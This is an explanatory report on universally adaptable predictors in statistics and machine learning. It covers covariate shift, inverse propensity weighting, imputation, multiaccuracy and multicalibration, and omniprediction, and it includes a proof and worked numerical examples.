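# Universal adaptability: training one predictor that works well under unknown distribution shift

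## Labelled data from one population, questions about many

In statistics and machine learning, a predictor is universally adaptable if it can be trained once, on labelled data from a single population, and then give estimates for other populations that are about as accurate as those of a standard method fitted to each one separately. Kim, Kern and colleagues defined this property in *Universal adaptability* (2022) and showed how to obtain it. They used tools from research on algorithmic fairness, which computer scientists had developed to keep predictions from being systematically wrong for particular groups of people.

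A hospital runs a study and records features of every patient, such as age, sex and smoking, together with an outcome, such as whether the patient died within a year. Other hospitals want to know the average outcome among their own patients, but they have only the features on file. A random sample from the whole country would help, but it would require coordinating hospitals everywhere, while data from a single hospital are cheap and easy to get, as Kim and colleagues point out. However, one hospital's patients may be younger or sicker than patients elsewhere, in which case its average outcome would be wrong for the other hospitals.

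Survey researchers have the same problem with online panels that anyone may join. *Deep Neural Networks for Doubly Robust Estimation with Nonprobability Survey Samples* (2026) explains that any sample collected without a known sampling design may miss parts of the population and over-represent others, which distorts its averages.

The *source*, s, is the population that supplied the labelled data. A *target*, t, is a population about which someone wants an estimate. The *covariates*, X, are the recorded features, and the outcome, Y, is a number between 0 and 1. A labelled record contains both X and Y, while an unlabelled one contains only X. For now, the aim is only to estimate the average of Y in the target, with no guarantee about any individual patient.

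### What can differ between two populations

Two populations can differ in their mix of covariates, in the way outcomes depend on those covariates, or in both. *Covariate shift* means that only the mix changes. For example, the target population may have more old patients, but an old patient's chance of dying is the same in both populations. Under *concept shift*, that chance changes.

*The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) illustrates two kinds of distribution shift with a neural network that controls traffic lights. The network's input is the number of vehicles in each lane. If traffic grows heavier, the network receives counts that were rare in its training data, which is covariate shift. If the same counts lead to a different flow of cars over the next minute than they did in training, that is concept shift.

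Kim and colleagues assume that the only shift is covariate shift, an assumption statisticians call *ignorability*. Given a person's covariates, knowing whether the person came from the source or the target does not help predict Y. In symbols, Pr(Y | X, s) = Pr(Y | X, t).

Whether ignorability holds depends on which covariates are recorded. Two US health surveys that Kim and colleagues use in one of their tests illustrate this. In the source survey, 27.67% of adults died within 15 years, compared with 17.57% in the target survey. Much of the gap comes from age, since people aged 75 and over make up 13.69% of the source and only 6.75% of the target. Applying the source's death rate for each age group to the target's age mix gives an average of about 20.6%, which accounts for about seven of the ten percentage points. The other three remain because death rates also differ within age groups. Among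 people aged 75 and over, for example, 90.47% died in the source and 86.25% in the target. With age as the only covariate, this remainder counts as concept shift. If X also includes health, smoking and income, some or all of the remainder may be covariate shift.

The theory also needs *overlap*, meaning that every kind of record that occurs in the target must also occur in the source. A study with no patients over 80 contains no information on how such patients fare, and reweighting can't supply it. In their lecture slides *Universal Adaptability*, Kim and Kern list this assumption under its other common name, positivity, and warn that neither their method nor the older ones can anticipate a shift toward people who are absent from the source. The source can, however, include kinds of records that the target lacks. If the target consists entirely of women, for example, the men in the source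 get a weight of zero.

Without overlap, even defining concept shift is difficult. If no source record has covariates x, there is no source outcome rate at x to compare with the target's. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) proposes pairing source points with target points by optimal transport, which matches one distribution to another at the least total transport cost, and then comparing outcomes within the pairs.

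### Estimating the target mean, by weights or by predictions

Suppose that age is the only covariate and that it has two values.

| | Young | Old | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome rate, both populations | 10% | 50% | |
| Share of the source | 80% | 20% | 18% |
| Share of the target | 40% | 60% | 34% |
| Density ratio w(x) | 0.5 | 3 | |
| Propensity score e(x) | 2/3 | 1/4 | |

The outcome rates are the same in both populations, so this is pure covariate shift. Using the source mean to estimate the target mean still gives a result that is 16 points too low.

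One remedy is to make the source look like the target. The *density ratio* w(x) measures how much more common covariates x are in the target than in the source:

w(x) = Pr(x | t) / Pr(x | s)

The weight is 40/80, or 0.5, for young people and 60/20, or 3, for old people. Among 1,000 labelled source records, 80 of the 800 young people and 100 of the 200 old people have the outcome. The weighted count is therefore 80 × 0.5 + 100 × 3 = 340. Dividing by 1,000 gives the target mean, 34%, using only source outcomes.

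In general, Eₛ[w(X) · Y] = Eₜ[Y], where Eₛ and Eₜ are averages over the source and the target. Multiplying by w turns each group's share of the source into its share of the target. Ignorability guarantees that each group has the same average outcome in both populations, and overlap guarantees that w has a nonzero denominator wherever the target has people.

With two age groups an analyst can count shares. With ten covariates most combinations occur once or never, so the analyst needs a model, and the usual one goes through the *propensity score*. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, introduced it for comparisons of a treatment with a control, as the probability that a person receives the treatment given the covariates. Here membership of the source takes the place of treatment. The analyst pools equal numbers of source and target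 records, removes the outcomes, and fits a model, most often a logistic regression, that predicts which population each record came from. The propensity score e(x) is the probability that a record with covariates x came from the source, and the density ratio follows from it:

w(x) = (1 − e(x)) / e(x)

In the example, 1,000 records from each population include 800 young people from the source and 400 from the target, so e is 2/3 and the ratio is 0.5. For the old, the counts are 200 and 600, so e is 1/4 and the ratio is 3. Pooling equal numbers of records is only a convention. *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) gives the general formula, which has an extra factor for the relative size of the two samples. With 1,000 source records and 250 target records, the counts for the old are 200 and 150, so the raw odds are 0.75, and multiplying by 1,000/250 = 4 gives 3 again.

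Estimating a target average by this kind of reweighting is called *inverse propensity score weighting*, or IPSW. Analysts have used propensity methods to study, for example, the effects of job-training programmes on later earnings and the effects of HIV therapy. Weighting makes the estimate less precise. In the example, the estimate depends heavily on 200 old people, and the 1,000 weighted records give about as much precision as 500 unweighted ones, by the survey sampler's usual rule of thumb (the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares).

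The terminology differs slightly between fields. Rosenbaum and Rubin call treatment assignment "strongly ignorable" if it is independent of the responses given the covariates and if everyone has some chance of receiving either treatment. The second condition is overlap, which must hold in both directions because a treatment effect compares two groups. Kim and colleagues use "ignorability" to mean only the independence.

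The alternative to weighting is *imputation*. The analyst uses the labelled source records to train a predictor p(x), which maps covariates to an expected outcome, then runs it on unlabelled target records and averages the outputs. If p predicts 10% for the young and 50% for the old, the target average is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 50% = 34%, the same answer as before. Survey statisticians call a version of this mass imputation, and have filled in the missing answers from the most similar respondent or from a regression. *Deep Neural Networks for Doubly Robust Estimation with Nonprobability Survey Samples* stresses that IPSW can go wrong if the model of who ends up in the sample is badly specified, and that imputation can go wrong if the model of the outcome is.

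Neither route protects against concept shift. If the old in the target population had a rate of 70%, the true mean would be 46%, but both estimates would stay at 34% because the unlabelled target records would be the same.

The choice between IPSW and imputation may matter little for a single target, but it matters a lot for fifty hospitals. IPSW needs a new propensity model for each hospital, and it needs the labelled source records again to compute each weighted average. Kim and Kern object that the burden of reweighting falls on the target communities, which may have the least data and money to spare. Ye and Li add that privacy rules can make repeated access to the raw records difficult. With imputation, the source team trains the predictor once and publishes it, and each hospital runs it on its own files. In a hospital with 90% young patients, the predictor from the example returns 14%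 without refitting.

For imputation to work, p must be accurate, or at least have errors that cancel out over the target population. A predictor that gave the true outcome rate for every x would work perfectly for every target, but no realistic study can learn one. The source health survey has 20,050 records and ten covariates. If each covariate took just four values, there would be 1,048,576 combinations, about fifty for every person in the survey. Any predictor trained on such data has to generalise across combinations and will be wrong for some of them. Even if its errors cancel out over the source population, they may well not cancel out over the target.

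### A calibrated predictor that misses by 16 points

A predictor is *calibrated* if, among the records that receive a prediction v, the average outcome is v, for every value v that it uses. Forecasters want this property because it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. A predictor that gives everybody 18% is calibrated on the source, because 18% is the only value it uses and the source average is 18%. But using its predictions to impute the target average gives 18% again, when the true average is 34%.

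The predictor is 8 points too high for the young and 32 points too low for the old. In the source, these errors cancel because 0.8 × 8 and 0.2 × 32 are both 6.4, so the predictor is calibrated on average for that mix of people. In the target, the old outnumber the young, and the average prediction is 0.6 × 32 − 0.4 × 8 = 16 points too low.

Models more realistic than a constant predictor can have the same defect. Ye and Li simulated an outcome that depended on five continuous features and two group labels, called gender and ethnicity. Random forests, a flexible method that averages many decision trees, often had a lower squared error than linear regression but could still have a larger bias within the groups. This is because ordinary linear regression makes the errors sum to zero within each labelled group of the training data if the group labels are among its inputs, while a random forest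 has no such constraint. When Ye and Li withheld the labels from the fitting, the linear model's group biases grew too.

To work well on other populations, a predictor therefore needs small average errors within many parts of the source population at once. Neither overall accuracy nor calibration is enough to ensure this.

### Two conditions from fairness research

Fairness researchers had already arrived at this requirement independently. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, start from the Gender Shades study of commercial face analysis, which found that the systems identified gender correctly about 90% of the time overall, but that accuracy for dark-skinned women and light-skinned men differed by as much as 34 percentage points. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024) cites a health care example from Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), who found that systems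 for managing high-risk patients had different calibration errors for different racial groups. If a clinic offers extra care to everyone above a fixed score, and the same score goes with worse health in one group than in another, equally sick people get unequal access to that care.

*Multicalibration* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2018) aims for meaningful predictions for every subpopulation that a given class of computations can identify, including overlapping ones, rather than just calibration for each race and each sex separately. It seeks to address discrimination that enters during training, even when the data are accurate. The preprint, *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), distinguishes this from prejudice already present in the data.

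This work produced two conditions, both of which begin with an *auditing class* C, a set of functions c(x) that assign a weight to each record. In the simplest case, c is 1 for members of some group and 0 for everyone else. Kim and colleagues let c take any real value, so it can also describe a reweighting of the whole source.

*Multiaccuracy* is the weaker condition. For a tolerance α, a predictor p is multiaccurate on the source if, for every c in C,

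| Eₛ[c(X) · (Y − p(X))] | ≤ α

The term Y − p(X) is the prediction error, and the condition limits its weighted average under every weighting in the class. Suppose c is 1 for the old and 0 for the young. The old are 20% of the source, and the lazy predictor is 32 percentage points too low for them, so its weighted average error is 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.064. It therefore fails the condition for any tolerance α below 0.064, even though it passes the calibration test. The predictor that gives 10% for the young and 50% for the old passes with α = 0.

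The tolerance α allows more bias in smaller groups, because the formula averages over the whole source. With α = 0.01, the bias can be as large as 5 points for a group that makes up 20% of the source and 50 points for one that makes up 2%. Protecting small groups requires a small α, and hence more data.

Kim, Ghorbani and Zou restrict C to classes that an algorithm can learn. If C contained every conceivable function, the predictor would have to reproduce the outcome exactly for everyone, which is impossible with a small sample. One of their examples of a learnable class is the set of all groups defined by up to four features, which includes each race and gender alone as well as combinations of a race, a gender and two other traits.

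*Multicalibration* is a stronger condition, which requires the same limit to hold among records that share a prediction, not just over the whole source. Suppose a predictor gives the young 10% and splits the old into two halves by a meaningless digit in the patient number. It gives one half 30% and the other 70%, although the true rate in both is 50%. Its average prediction for the old is correct, so it passes a multiaccuracy audit on the young and the old. Multicalibration rules it out, because the old people given 30% have the outcome 50% of the time. The example also shows that multiaccuracy does not imply calibration, and the lazy predictor showed that the converse fails too.

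The split predictor does not distort the estimate of a target's average outcome if the target's old people fall evenly into the two halves, but it would badly mislead a doctor who looked up one patient.

### The name "multicalibration" in the 2022 paper

In the main text of the original article, Kim and colleagues define "multicalibration" by the formula given above for multiaccuracy, with no reference to records that share a prediction. They explain in a footnote that the 2018 work had two variants and that they use "the weaker variant, often called 'multiaccuracy'", which suffices for their main result, while the stronger version yields a stronger guarantee.

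Kim and Kern also call the weaker formula "multicalibration" in their slides. *Universal Adaptability*, a later talk by Kern and Kreuter, uses "multicalibration" for the formula near the beginning and "multi-accuracy" for almost the same formula in the part on treatment effects. This report always calls the weaker condition multiaccuracy, whatever name a source gives it.

The reliable way to tell multiaccuracy from multicalibration is to check what the weighting function may depend on. Ye and Li write this function as h(X, f(X)), where f is the predictor, so one definition covers both conditions. The condition is multiaccuracy if h depends only on the covariates, and multicalibration if h can also single out records whose prediction lies in a given range.

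## What it means for a predictor to be universally adaptable

A research team that publishes one predictor for fifty hospitals can't promise that every estimate will be right to within a point, because some hospitals may differ from the source in ways the training data barely cover. Kim and colleagues therefore judge the predictor by comparing it with IPSW at each hospital.

### The definition

Let μₜ be the true average outcome in target t. Imputation estimates it by Eₜ[p(X)], the average prediction over the target. IPSW needs a propensity model σ, which the analyst picks from a class Σ, such as all logistic regressions on the recorded covariates. Let σₜ be the model in Σ that best fits the shift from the source to t, and let wₜ(x) = (1 − σₜ(x)) / σₜ(x) be the weight it gives to a record. Then p is *(Σ, β)-universally adaptable* if, for every target t,

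| Eₜ[p(X)] − μₜ | ≤ | Eₛ[wₜ(X) · Y] − μₜ | + β

The left side is the error of the imputed mean, and the right side is the error of IPSW plus an allowance β. With β = 0.02, the predictor's error can be up to two percentage points larger than that of IPSW.

The inequality compares only averages, computed exactly over whole populations. This favors IPSW in one respect. The comparison includes noise from training p, because p is the predictor the team ended up with, but it leaves out the noise that uneven weights add to a real IPSW estimate.

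A claim of universal adaptability means little without a description of Σ, because Σ determines how much the definition requires. In the earlier example, the outcome rate is 10% for the young and 50% for the old, and 20% of the source is old. If Σ contains only a model that ignores the covariates and gives everybody a propensity score of 1/2, every weight is 1, and IPSW returns the source mean of 18% for every target. A constant predictor that gives everybody 18% does equally well, so it is universally adaptable with β = 0, even though it is off by 16 points on a target that is 60% old. If Σ instead contains every function of age, IPSW is exact for any target that differs from the source only in its age mix. The constant predictor then needs a β of at least 0.32, which is its error on a target made up entirely of old people.

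The definition also requires a single β to cover every target, including those whose shift Σ fits poorly. The earlier predictor splits old people by a meaningless digit in the patient number and predicts 30% for one half and 70% for the other, when the true rate in both is 50%. Its average is right for every age mix, but a target could contain only old people from the 30% half. A propensity model based on age alone describes that shift badly because it doesn't use the digit, yet its estimate is still correct because the digit has nothing to do with the outcome. The predictor's estimate is 20 points too low, so β must be at least 0.20. Kim and colleagues' theorem avoids this problem by letting the allowance grow when Σ fits a particular shift poorly.

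Kim and colleagues point out in their slides that a predictor giving the true outcome rate for each x is universally adaptable with β = 0 for any Σ, although no realistic study can learn it. Limiting Σ makes the goal easier, because the predictor then has to match only a limited competitor.

The slides also compare against a slightly stronger version of IPSW than the article does. The article's version uses the model that fits the shift best, while the slides' version uses whichever model in Σ gives the smallest error in the final estimate. These models can differ, since one that overweights sick men and underweights sick women might still get the average right by luck. An analyst couldn't deliberately choose the model with the smallest error without already knowing the true average.

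Later papers describe universal adaptability in two ways. *HappyMap* (2023) keeps the relative definition, in which the predictor does nearly as well as the best propensity reweighting in a class. *Multi-CATE* (2024) describes a predictor with small bias on any covariate distribution within a broad class of unknown shifts. This second description is an absolute guarantee, which follows from the first only where the best reweighting itself has a small error.

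### Who needs which data, and when

The predictor p stays fixed when it is applied to a new population, although "adaptable" suggests a model that changes. Estimates differ between hospitals only because their unlabelled records differ. If a hospital's patient population ages, the hospital can average p's predictions again over its current records. The table follows the comparison that Kim and colleagues presented to survey researchers.

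| | IPSW | Universally adaptable predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Data for fitting the model | Unlabelled source and target records | Labelled source records |
| Data for computing the estimate | Labelled source records | Unlabelled target records |
| Work for each new target | Fit a propensity model and reweight the source | Average the predictions |

The source team can therefore finish its work before it knows who the targets are.

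The estimate may not require many target records either. In the age example, a hospital with 60% old patients could draw 100 files at random and average the predictions. If p gives the correct rates, the standard error is about 2 points. Following 100 patients until their outcomes were known would give a standard error of nearly 5 points, because outcomes of 0 or 1 vary more than predictions of 10% or 50%. The files have to represent the hospital's patients, and the hospital has to record the covariates the same way the source did. If it counts former smokers as smokers and the source didn't, the average will be wrong.

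Publishing such a predictor could help communities that can't afford good data or propensity modelling, as Kim and colleagues suggest. But a hospital without outcome data can't compute either side of the inequality, so it has to take the guarantee on trust. An analyst who fits a propensity model can see when few source patients resemble the hospital's, because a handful of records receive enormous weights. Averaging predictions doesn't reveal this problem. The source team could help by publishing a summary of its own covariates alongside p.

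### Hard cases

Suppose Σ consists of logistic regressions in which age enters as a single linear term, so the weights either rise or fall steadily with age. If the target is a commuter suburb full of middle-aged people, no model in Σ can give the middle-aged the largest weights. IPSW may be badly wrong, and the predictor can be just as wrong and still meet the definition. It may still do much better, since a predictor with accurate rates at every age would be accurate in the suburb. The definition limits how much larger the predictor's error can be than IPSW's, so an analyst who wants to know the actual error has to consider how well Σ describes the shift.

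A target can also be a single subgroup of the source. Kim and colleagues treat this as an extreme shift, in which people outside the group have no chance of belonging to the target. If the target is the old people in the example, each old person gets a weight of 5 (one divided by their 20% share), and each young person gets zero. For targets of this kind, the fairness requirement and the statistical one are the same, because both require an accurate average for every subgroup.

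Whether the definition protects a subgroup depends on Σ. A logistic regression that is linear in age can single out people over 75 fairly well if its curve is very steep, but it can't single out people aged 45 to 64. A regression with a separate term for each age band can single out either group.

The definition fails without overlap, so "every target" has to mean every target that overlaps with the source. Suppose a study enrolled nobody over 80, and half of a target's patients are over 80. The outcome rate is 20% for the younger half and 30% for the older half, so the true mean is 25%. IPSW can reweight only the people under 80. If the analyst rescales the weights to average 1, as is common, the estimate is 20%, which is 5 points too low. The predictor p also gives predictions for patients over 80, but no source outcomes constrain them. If p extends an upward trend in age and predicts 90%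 for these patients, the imputed mean is 55%, which is 30 points too high. The allowance β would have to be at least 0.25 to cover the difference between the two errors, and the analyst could not detect this from the source data.

### Multilevel regression with poststratification

Survey researchers have long used one fitted model to make estimates for many places. *Multilevel regression with poststratification*, or MRP, is the dominant method for estimating public opinion in small areas such as US states or Swiss cantons, according to Marbach (2026), in *Bounding MrP*. It has two steps. The researcher fits a model to a national survey that predicts opinion from characteristics such as age, sex and education. The multilevel structure pulls the estimates for rare combinations towards those for similar people, so that three respondents don't determine the result for a whole group. The researcher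 then predicts opinion for every combination of characteristics, called a cell, and averages over an area's cells:

estimate for area g = Σ_c π_c · y_c

The sum runs over the cells c, y_c is the prediction for cell c, and π_c is that cell's share of the area's population. This is imputation with a table of counts in place of individual records, so *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues, 2026) puts MRP in the same family as mass imputation. The methods in that family also assume that the only shift is covariate shift.

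MRP relies on the outcome model being right. Kawano and colleagues note that nobody has shown MRP to be *doubly robust*, meaning accurate whenever either the outcome model or the model of who ends up in the sample is correct. A universally adaptable predictor, by contrast, can predict individual outcomes poorly and still give a good average, provided that some model in Σ captures the shift well enough for IPSW to work. MRP researchers also usually know in advance which areas they want estimates for. The survey often includes people from each area, and the model can include a term for the area, whereas Kim and colleagues want estimates for places that contributed no training data.

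If a target has no individual records, both approaches need a table that shows how often each combination of covariates occurs. Census offices often withhold such tables for small areas to protect privacy. Suppose p predicts 50% for old smokers and 10% for everybody else. A town reports that half its adults are old and half smoke, but not how many do both. The share of old smokers could be anything from 0 to 50%, so the imputed mean could be anything from 10% to 30%. If we guess that age and smoking are unrelated, the imputed mean is 20%.

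Marbach proposes finding the smallest and largest estimates that agree with the published tables and reporting the whole range between them. In the Swiss referendums Marbach analysed, these ranges were narrow enough to separate areas with more support from areas with less. No range is needed if the predictor p simply adds some points for age and some for smoking, because the separate totals for age and smoking are then enough to give a single estimate. But a predictor flexible enough to adapt to many targets will probably not be that simple.

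### Other methods with similar names

In *domain generalization*, researchers try to train a model that works on populations absent from training, usually with labelled data from several sources. They often look for patterns that hold in all the sources, hoping they will hold elsewhere, and generally judge a model by its accuracy on individual cases. Universal adaptability needs only one source and concerns averages. But the two can be combined, and Ye and Li extend the theory to a source that pools several populations.

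*Test-time adaptation* changes the model after deployment. For example, an image classifier trained without foggy pictures might update its parameters using unlabelled foggy ones. Two hospitals that started with the same model would then end up with different ones. A universally adaptable predictor stays fixed, so it gives the same prediction for the same covariates at both hospitals.

The most confusing name is *universal domain adaptation*, which *Tackling Dimensional Collapse toward Comprehensive Universal Domain Adaptation* (2024) credits to You and colleagues (2019). Here "universal" refers to the set of possible labels. Suppose the labelled source pictures show cats, dogs and horses, and the unlabelled target pictures show dogs, horses and zebras. The learner is not told which animals the two sets share. It must match the dogs and horses across the sets, avoid labelling any target picture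 a cat, and mark the zebras as unknown. *Universal Domain Adaptation Benchmark for Time Series Data Representation* (2025) describes the same two tasks, aligning the shared classes and detecting the unknown ones. The learner trains on data from the particular target, which Kim and colleagues want to avoid. In their setting, the outcome also has the same meaning everywhere.

### Omniprediction

A more closely related idea is *omniprediction*, which *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) introduced for users who share a population but have different aims. For example, a clinic that considers a missed illness nine times as bad as a needless treatment should treat anyone whose risk is above 10%, while a clinic that considers the two mistakes equally bad should treat only above 50%. A *loss function* ℓ(a, y) measures how bad it is to take action a when the outcome turns out to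 be y. The usual practice is to train a model to minimise one chosen loss, so each clinic would need its own model.

An omnipredictor serves them all. Let L be a family of losses and H a class of rival models, each of which maps covariates directly to actions. A predictor p is an omnipredictor if, for every ℓ in L, there is a rule k that turns predictions into actions such that

E[ℓ(k(p(X)), Y)] ≤ min over h in H of E[ℓ(h(X), Y)] + δ

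For the first clinic, k is "treat if the prediction exceeds 10%". The inequality has the same form as the one for universal adaptability, with a competitor and a small allowance on the right. But this inequality must hold for every loss, and all its averages come from one fixed population.

Neither property guarantees the other. Suppose the outcome is yes or no and H contains only models that treat everybody alike. Then the predictor that gives everybody 18% is a perfect omnipredictor on the source, because the best single action for everybody depends only on the overall rate. Its estimate for the older target is still off by 16 points.

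Both goals can nevertheless draw on the same fairness conditions. Gopalan and colleagues showed that a multicalibrated predictor is an omnipredictor for a broad family of convex losses. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, use a more direct route, which combines a form of calibration with multiaccuracy for the functions

c(x) = ℓ(h(x), 1) − ℓ(h(x), 0)

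Each of these functions c(x) measures how much the loss from a competing predictor h's action depends on the outcome. For squared error, c(x) is 1 − 2h(x). Universal adaptability uses density ratios instead. A team that wanted both properties could include both kinds of function in its auditing class.

Omniprediction doesn't require full multicalibration. In *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025) consider a central body, such as a weather service, that issues probabilities to many users. They prove that with n training records, the error of a method that aims for multicalibration can't in general shrink faster than n^(−2/5), while omniprediction can reach about n^(−1/2). Halving the error therefore takes at least 5.7 times as much data with multicalibration and about 4 times as much with omniprediction.

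Until recently, the general methods that used the least data produced randomized predictors. These could give two identical patients different predictions, which would be awkward in a published predictor. Noarov and Roth removed the randomness without using substantially more data.

*Panprediction* (Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2025) combines many losses with many subgroups. For example, an intensive care doctor and an actuary judge predictions by different losses and care about different patients. The predictor must do nearly as well as the best competing predictor for each pair of a loss and a group. The allowed gap in performance is proportional to one over the square root of the group's share of the population, so a group with a 1% share is allowed ten times the gap allowed for the whole population.

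If each group counts as a target, this comes close to universal adaptability. But the team has to specify the possible groups before training, and the guarantee doesn't cover a target where the mix of people within a group is different.

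## Why removing bias under every plausible reweighting is enough

The source team doesn't know which hospitals will use its predictor, but any target that overlaps with the source is the source with different weights on its records. If the team makes sure that the predictor's average error is close to zero under every plausible weighting, it has in effect tested the predictor on all of those targets in advance. In their slides, Kim and colleagues describe this as imagining the source data under the shift described by each propensity model in Σ and making sure the predictor is valid there.

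### The theorem

A propensity model σ gives a record the weight c(x) = (1 − σ(x)) / σ(x). Let C(Σ) be the set of all weightings that come from models in Σ. The *misspecification error* Δ of a model, for a given target, is the average gap over the source between the true density ratio and the model's weights:

Δ = Eₛ | w(X) − c(X) |

Kim and colleagues prove that if p is multiaccurate on the source for the class C(Σ), with tolerance α, then for every target and every model in Σ it meets the definition of universal adaptability with β = α + Δ. In fact a stronger statement holds, because α + Δ limits the error itself:

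| Eₜ[p(X)] − μₜ | ≤ α + Δ

The error of IPSW can't be negative, so adding it to the right side gives the inequality in the definition.

### The proof

1. The true mean μₜ is Eₜ[Y], so the predictor's error on the target is the absolute value of Eₜ[Y − p(X)].
2. Reweighting turns this target average into a source average, Eₛ[w(X) · (Y − p(X))].
3. Write w as c + (w − c), where c comes from any model in Σ. The source average splits into Eₛ[c(X) · (Y − p(X))] and Eₛ[(w(X) − c(X)) · (Y − p(X))].
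4. Multiaccuracy limits the part with c to α. In the part with w − c, both Y and p(X) lie between 0 and 1, so their difference is at most 1 in size, and the whole part is at most Eₛ|w(X) − c(X)|, which is Δ.

Step 2 is the main step because it expresses the error on a population that nobody has sampled as a weighted average of errors on the source, which can be measured. For example, the earlier predictor that gives everybody 18% has errors Y − p that average −8 points for the young and +32 points for the old. For the target that is 60% old, multiplying each group's source share, weight and error, then adding the results, gives 0.8 × 0.5 × (−8) + 0.2 × 3 × 32 = 16 points, which is exactly how far off the predictor's estimate is for that target.

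Step 2 also shows that the condition is close to necessary. If c is the density ratio of some possible target, then the result of the audit with c equals the error on that target, so a predictor that fails the audit by 16 points must be wrong by 16 points on that target.

The inequality holds for every model in Σ, including whichever one best describes the target, so neither the source team nor the hospital has to find the c in step 3. Multiaccuracy is enough because the proof doesn't require grouping records by their prediction.

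### How much error the bound permits

The tolerance α is a property of the predictor, but Δ depends on the target. So although the theorem holds for any target, its guarantee is useful only for targets whose density ratio is nearly in C(Σ).

If the model's weights average 1 over the source, they describe an imagined target, and Δ is twice the share of people who would have to change groups to turn it into the real one. Suppose the real target is 60% old and the best model in Σ describes one that is 40% old. A fifth of the people would have to change groups, so Δ is 0.4, and the theorem permits an error of 40 points plus α. Even with α = 0, the theorem guarantees an error below two points only if fewer than one person in a hundred would have to change groups.

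That is a demanding standard, but the actual error is often much smaller than the bound. Let p*(x) be the true outcome rate at x. Since w − c depends only on the covariates, the remainder in step 3 equals

Eₛ[(w(X) − c(X)) · (p*(X) − p(X))]

This multiplies the error in the weights by the error in the predictions. If p is within 5 points of the true rate for every x, the remainder is at most 0.05 × Δ, which is two points in the example instead of 40. A multiaccurate predictor thus has a form of double robustness, meaning it does well if either some model in Σ describes the shift or its own predictions are accurate. Moderate success at both also helps. A team should therefore start from the best predictor it can train rather than rely on the audits alone.

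The formula for Δ in the main text of the article is wrong. Kim and colleagues take the gap between the odds σ/(1 − σ), but the weights and the proof use (1 − σ)/σ. Suppose groups A and B each make up 1% of the source, but 50% and 25% of the target. Their true weights are 50 and 25, and the model swaps them. The correct Δ is 0.5, while the printed formula gives 0.0004. Now let p be 80 points too low for A, 40 points too high for B and right for everybody else. It passes the audit under the model's weights perfectly, since 0.25 × 80 = 0.5 × 40, but its estimate for the target is 30 points too low. If the true rates in A and B are 90% and 10%, IPSW with the same weights is off by only 20 points. This example would contradict the theorem if Δ were computed with the printed formula, but the theorem is true with the corrected one.

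### What the proof depends on

Without *ignorability*, step 2 fails for Y, because reweighted source outcomes no longer have the target's average.

*Overlap* keeps w finite. *Multi-Accurate CATE is Robust to Unknown Covariate Shifts* (Kern, Kim and Zhou, 2024) extends the approach to estimates of how much a treatment helps different kinds of patients. Its definition of a valid shift includes overlap by requiring the density ratio to be finite and to average 1 over the training population. This must hold separately for treated and untreated patients, since each group has its own regression.

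If a share ρ of the target is people of a kind absent from the source, w averages only 1 − ρ, and step 2 leaves those people out. The predictor could be wrong by up to 100 points for each of them, so the bound grows to α + Δ + ρ. For the hospital where half the patients are over 80 and the study enrolled nobody that old, ρ is 0.5, and the bound is almost uninformative.

A weighted audit can become imprecise even before overlap fails completely. If a group makes up 1% of the source and half of the target, its weight is 50. With 10,000 labelled records and typical prediction errors of 0.4, an unweighted audit has a standard error of about 0.4 points. Weighting raises this to about 2 points, because the result then depends mostly on 100 people. The weighted audit therefore can't confirm a tolerance much below 2 points. IPSW has the same problem because it gives those 100 people the same weights.

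Multiaccuracy must hold in the source population, and passing an audit on the training records doesn't establish that. A model that memorises every training record makes no errors on those records, so it passes every such audit, yet it may be badly biased for new people from the same source.

Prediction errors in step 4 are at most 1 because of the outcome's scale. If the outcome were income with a range of 50,000 dollars, Δ would be multiplied by 50,000 dollars.

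The last premise is that C is rich enough for Δ to be small, and it is easy to get wrong.

### Two drugs and a linear audit

Suppose half of a hospital's patients take drug A and, independently, half take drug B. Taking either drug alone raises the complication rate from 20% to 60%, but taking both leaves it at 20%.

| Drugs taken | Complication rate | Share of source | Share of target | Density ratio w |
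|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 25% | 1% | 0.04 |
| Only A | 60% | 25% | 9% | 0.36 |
| Only B | 60% | 25% | 9% | 0.36 |
| Both | 20% | 25% | 81% | 3.24 |

The source average is 40%, and the average is also 40% among patients who take A, those who don't take A, those who take B, and those who don't take B. A predictor that gives everybody 40% therefore has no bias in any of these groups. It also passes every linear audit, meaning any audit whose weighting has the form a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, where x₁ is 1 for patients who take A and 0 for the others, and x₂ is defined the same way for B. An ordinary linear regression on the two drugs would produce this predictor.

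If the only change in a target is that 90% of patients take A, half still take exactly one drug, so the true mean is still 40% and the predictor is right. In the target shown in the table, 90% take A and 90% take B, so only 18% take exactly one drug. The true mean is then 0.82 × 20% + 0.18 × 60% = 27.2%, and the predictor's estimate of 40% is 12.8 points too high.

IPSW would handle this target correctly. The density ratio is 0.04 × 9^x₁ × 9^x₂, so its logarithm is linear in the two covariates. A logistic regression with one term for each drug and no interaction can fit this ratio exactly, and IPSW returns 27.2%. The theorem still holds because C(Σ) for logistic regression contains exponentials of linear functions, and the constant predictor fails the audit with this exponential by 12.8 points. A team that chose a linear auditor because the propensity model was described as "linear" would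 miss the problem.

The closest linear weighting to w gives 2.6 to patients who take both drugs, 1 to those who take one and −0.6 to those who take neither. It differs from w by 0.64 in every cell, so Δ, the gap between the two kinds of function, is 0.64. The predictor is wrong by 20 points in every cell, so the product formula for the remainder gives 0.64 × 20 = 12.8 points, which in this case is exactly the error.

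Linear audits do much better when shifts are small. If the share taking each drug rises to 60%, the constant predictor is off by 0.8 points, compared with 3.2 points at 70% and 7.2 at 80%. The error quadruples whenever the distance from 50% doubles, so a test on mildly different populations could make the predictor look safe.

Kern and colleagues point out that when a model is too simple to represent the true rates, its best fit can depend on the mix of covariates. Refitting the linear regression on labelled records from this target would give 84.8% minus 32 points for each drug, or 20.8% for patients who take both, compared with 40% from the source regression. Each regression is the best linear fit for its own population. If the model could represent the true rates, its best fit would not depend on the mix.

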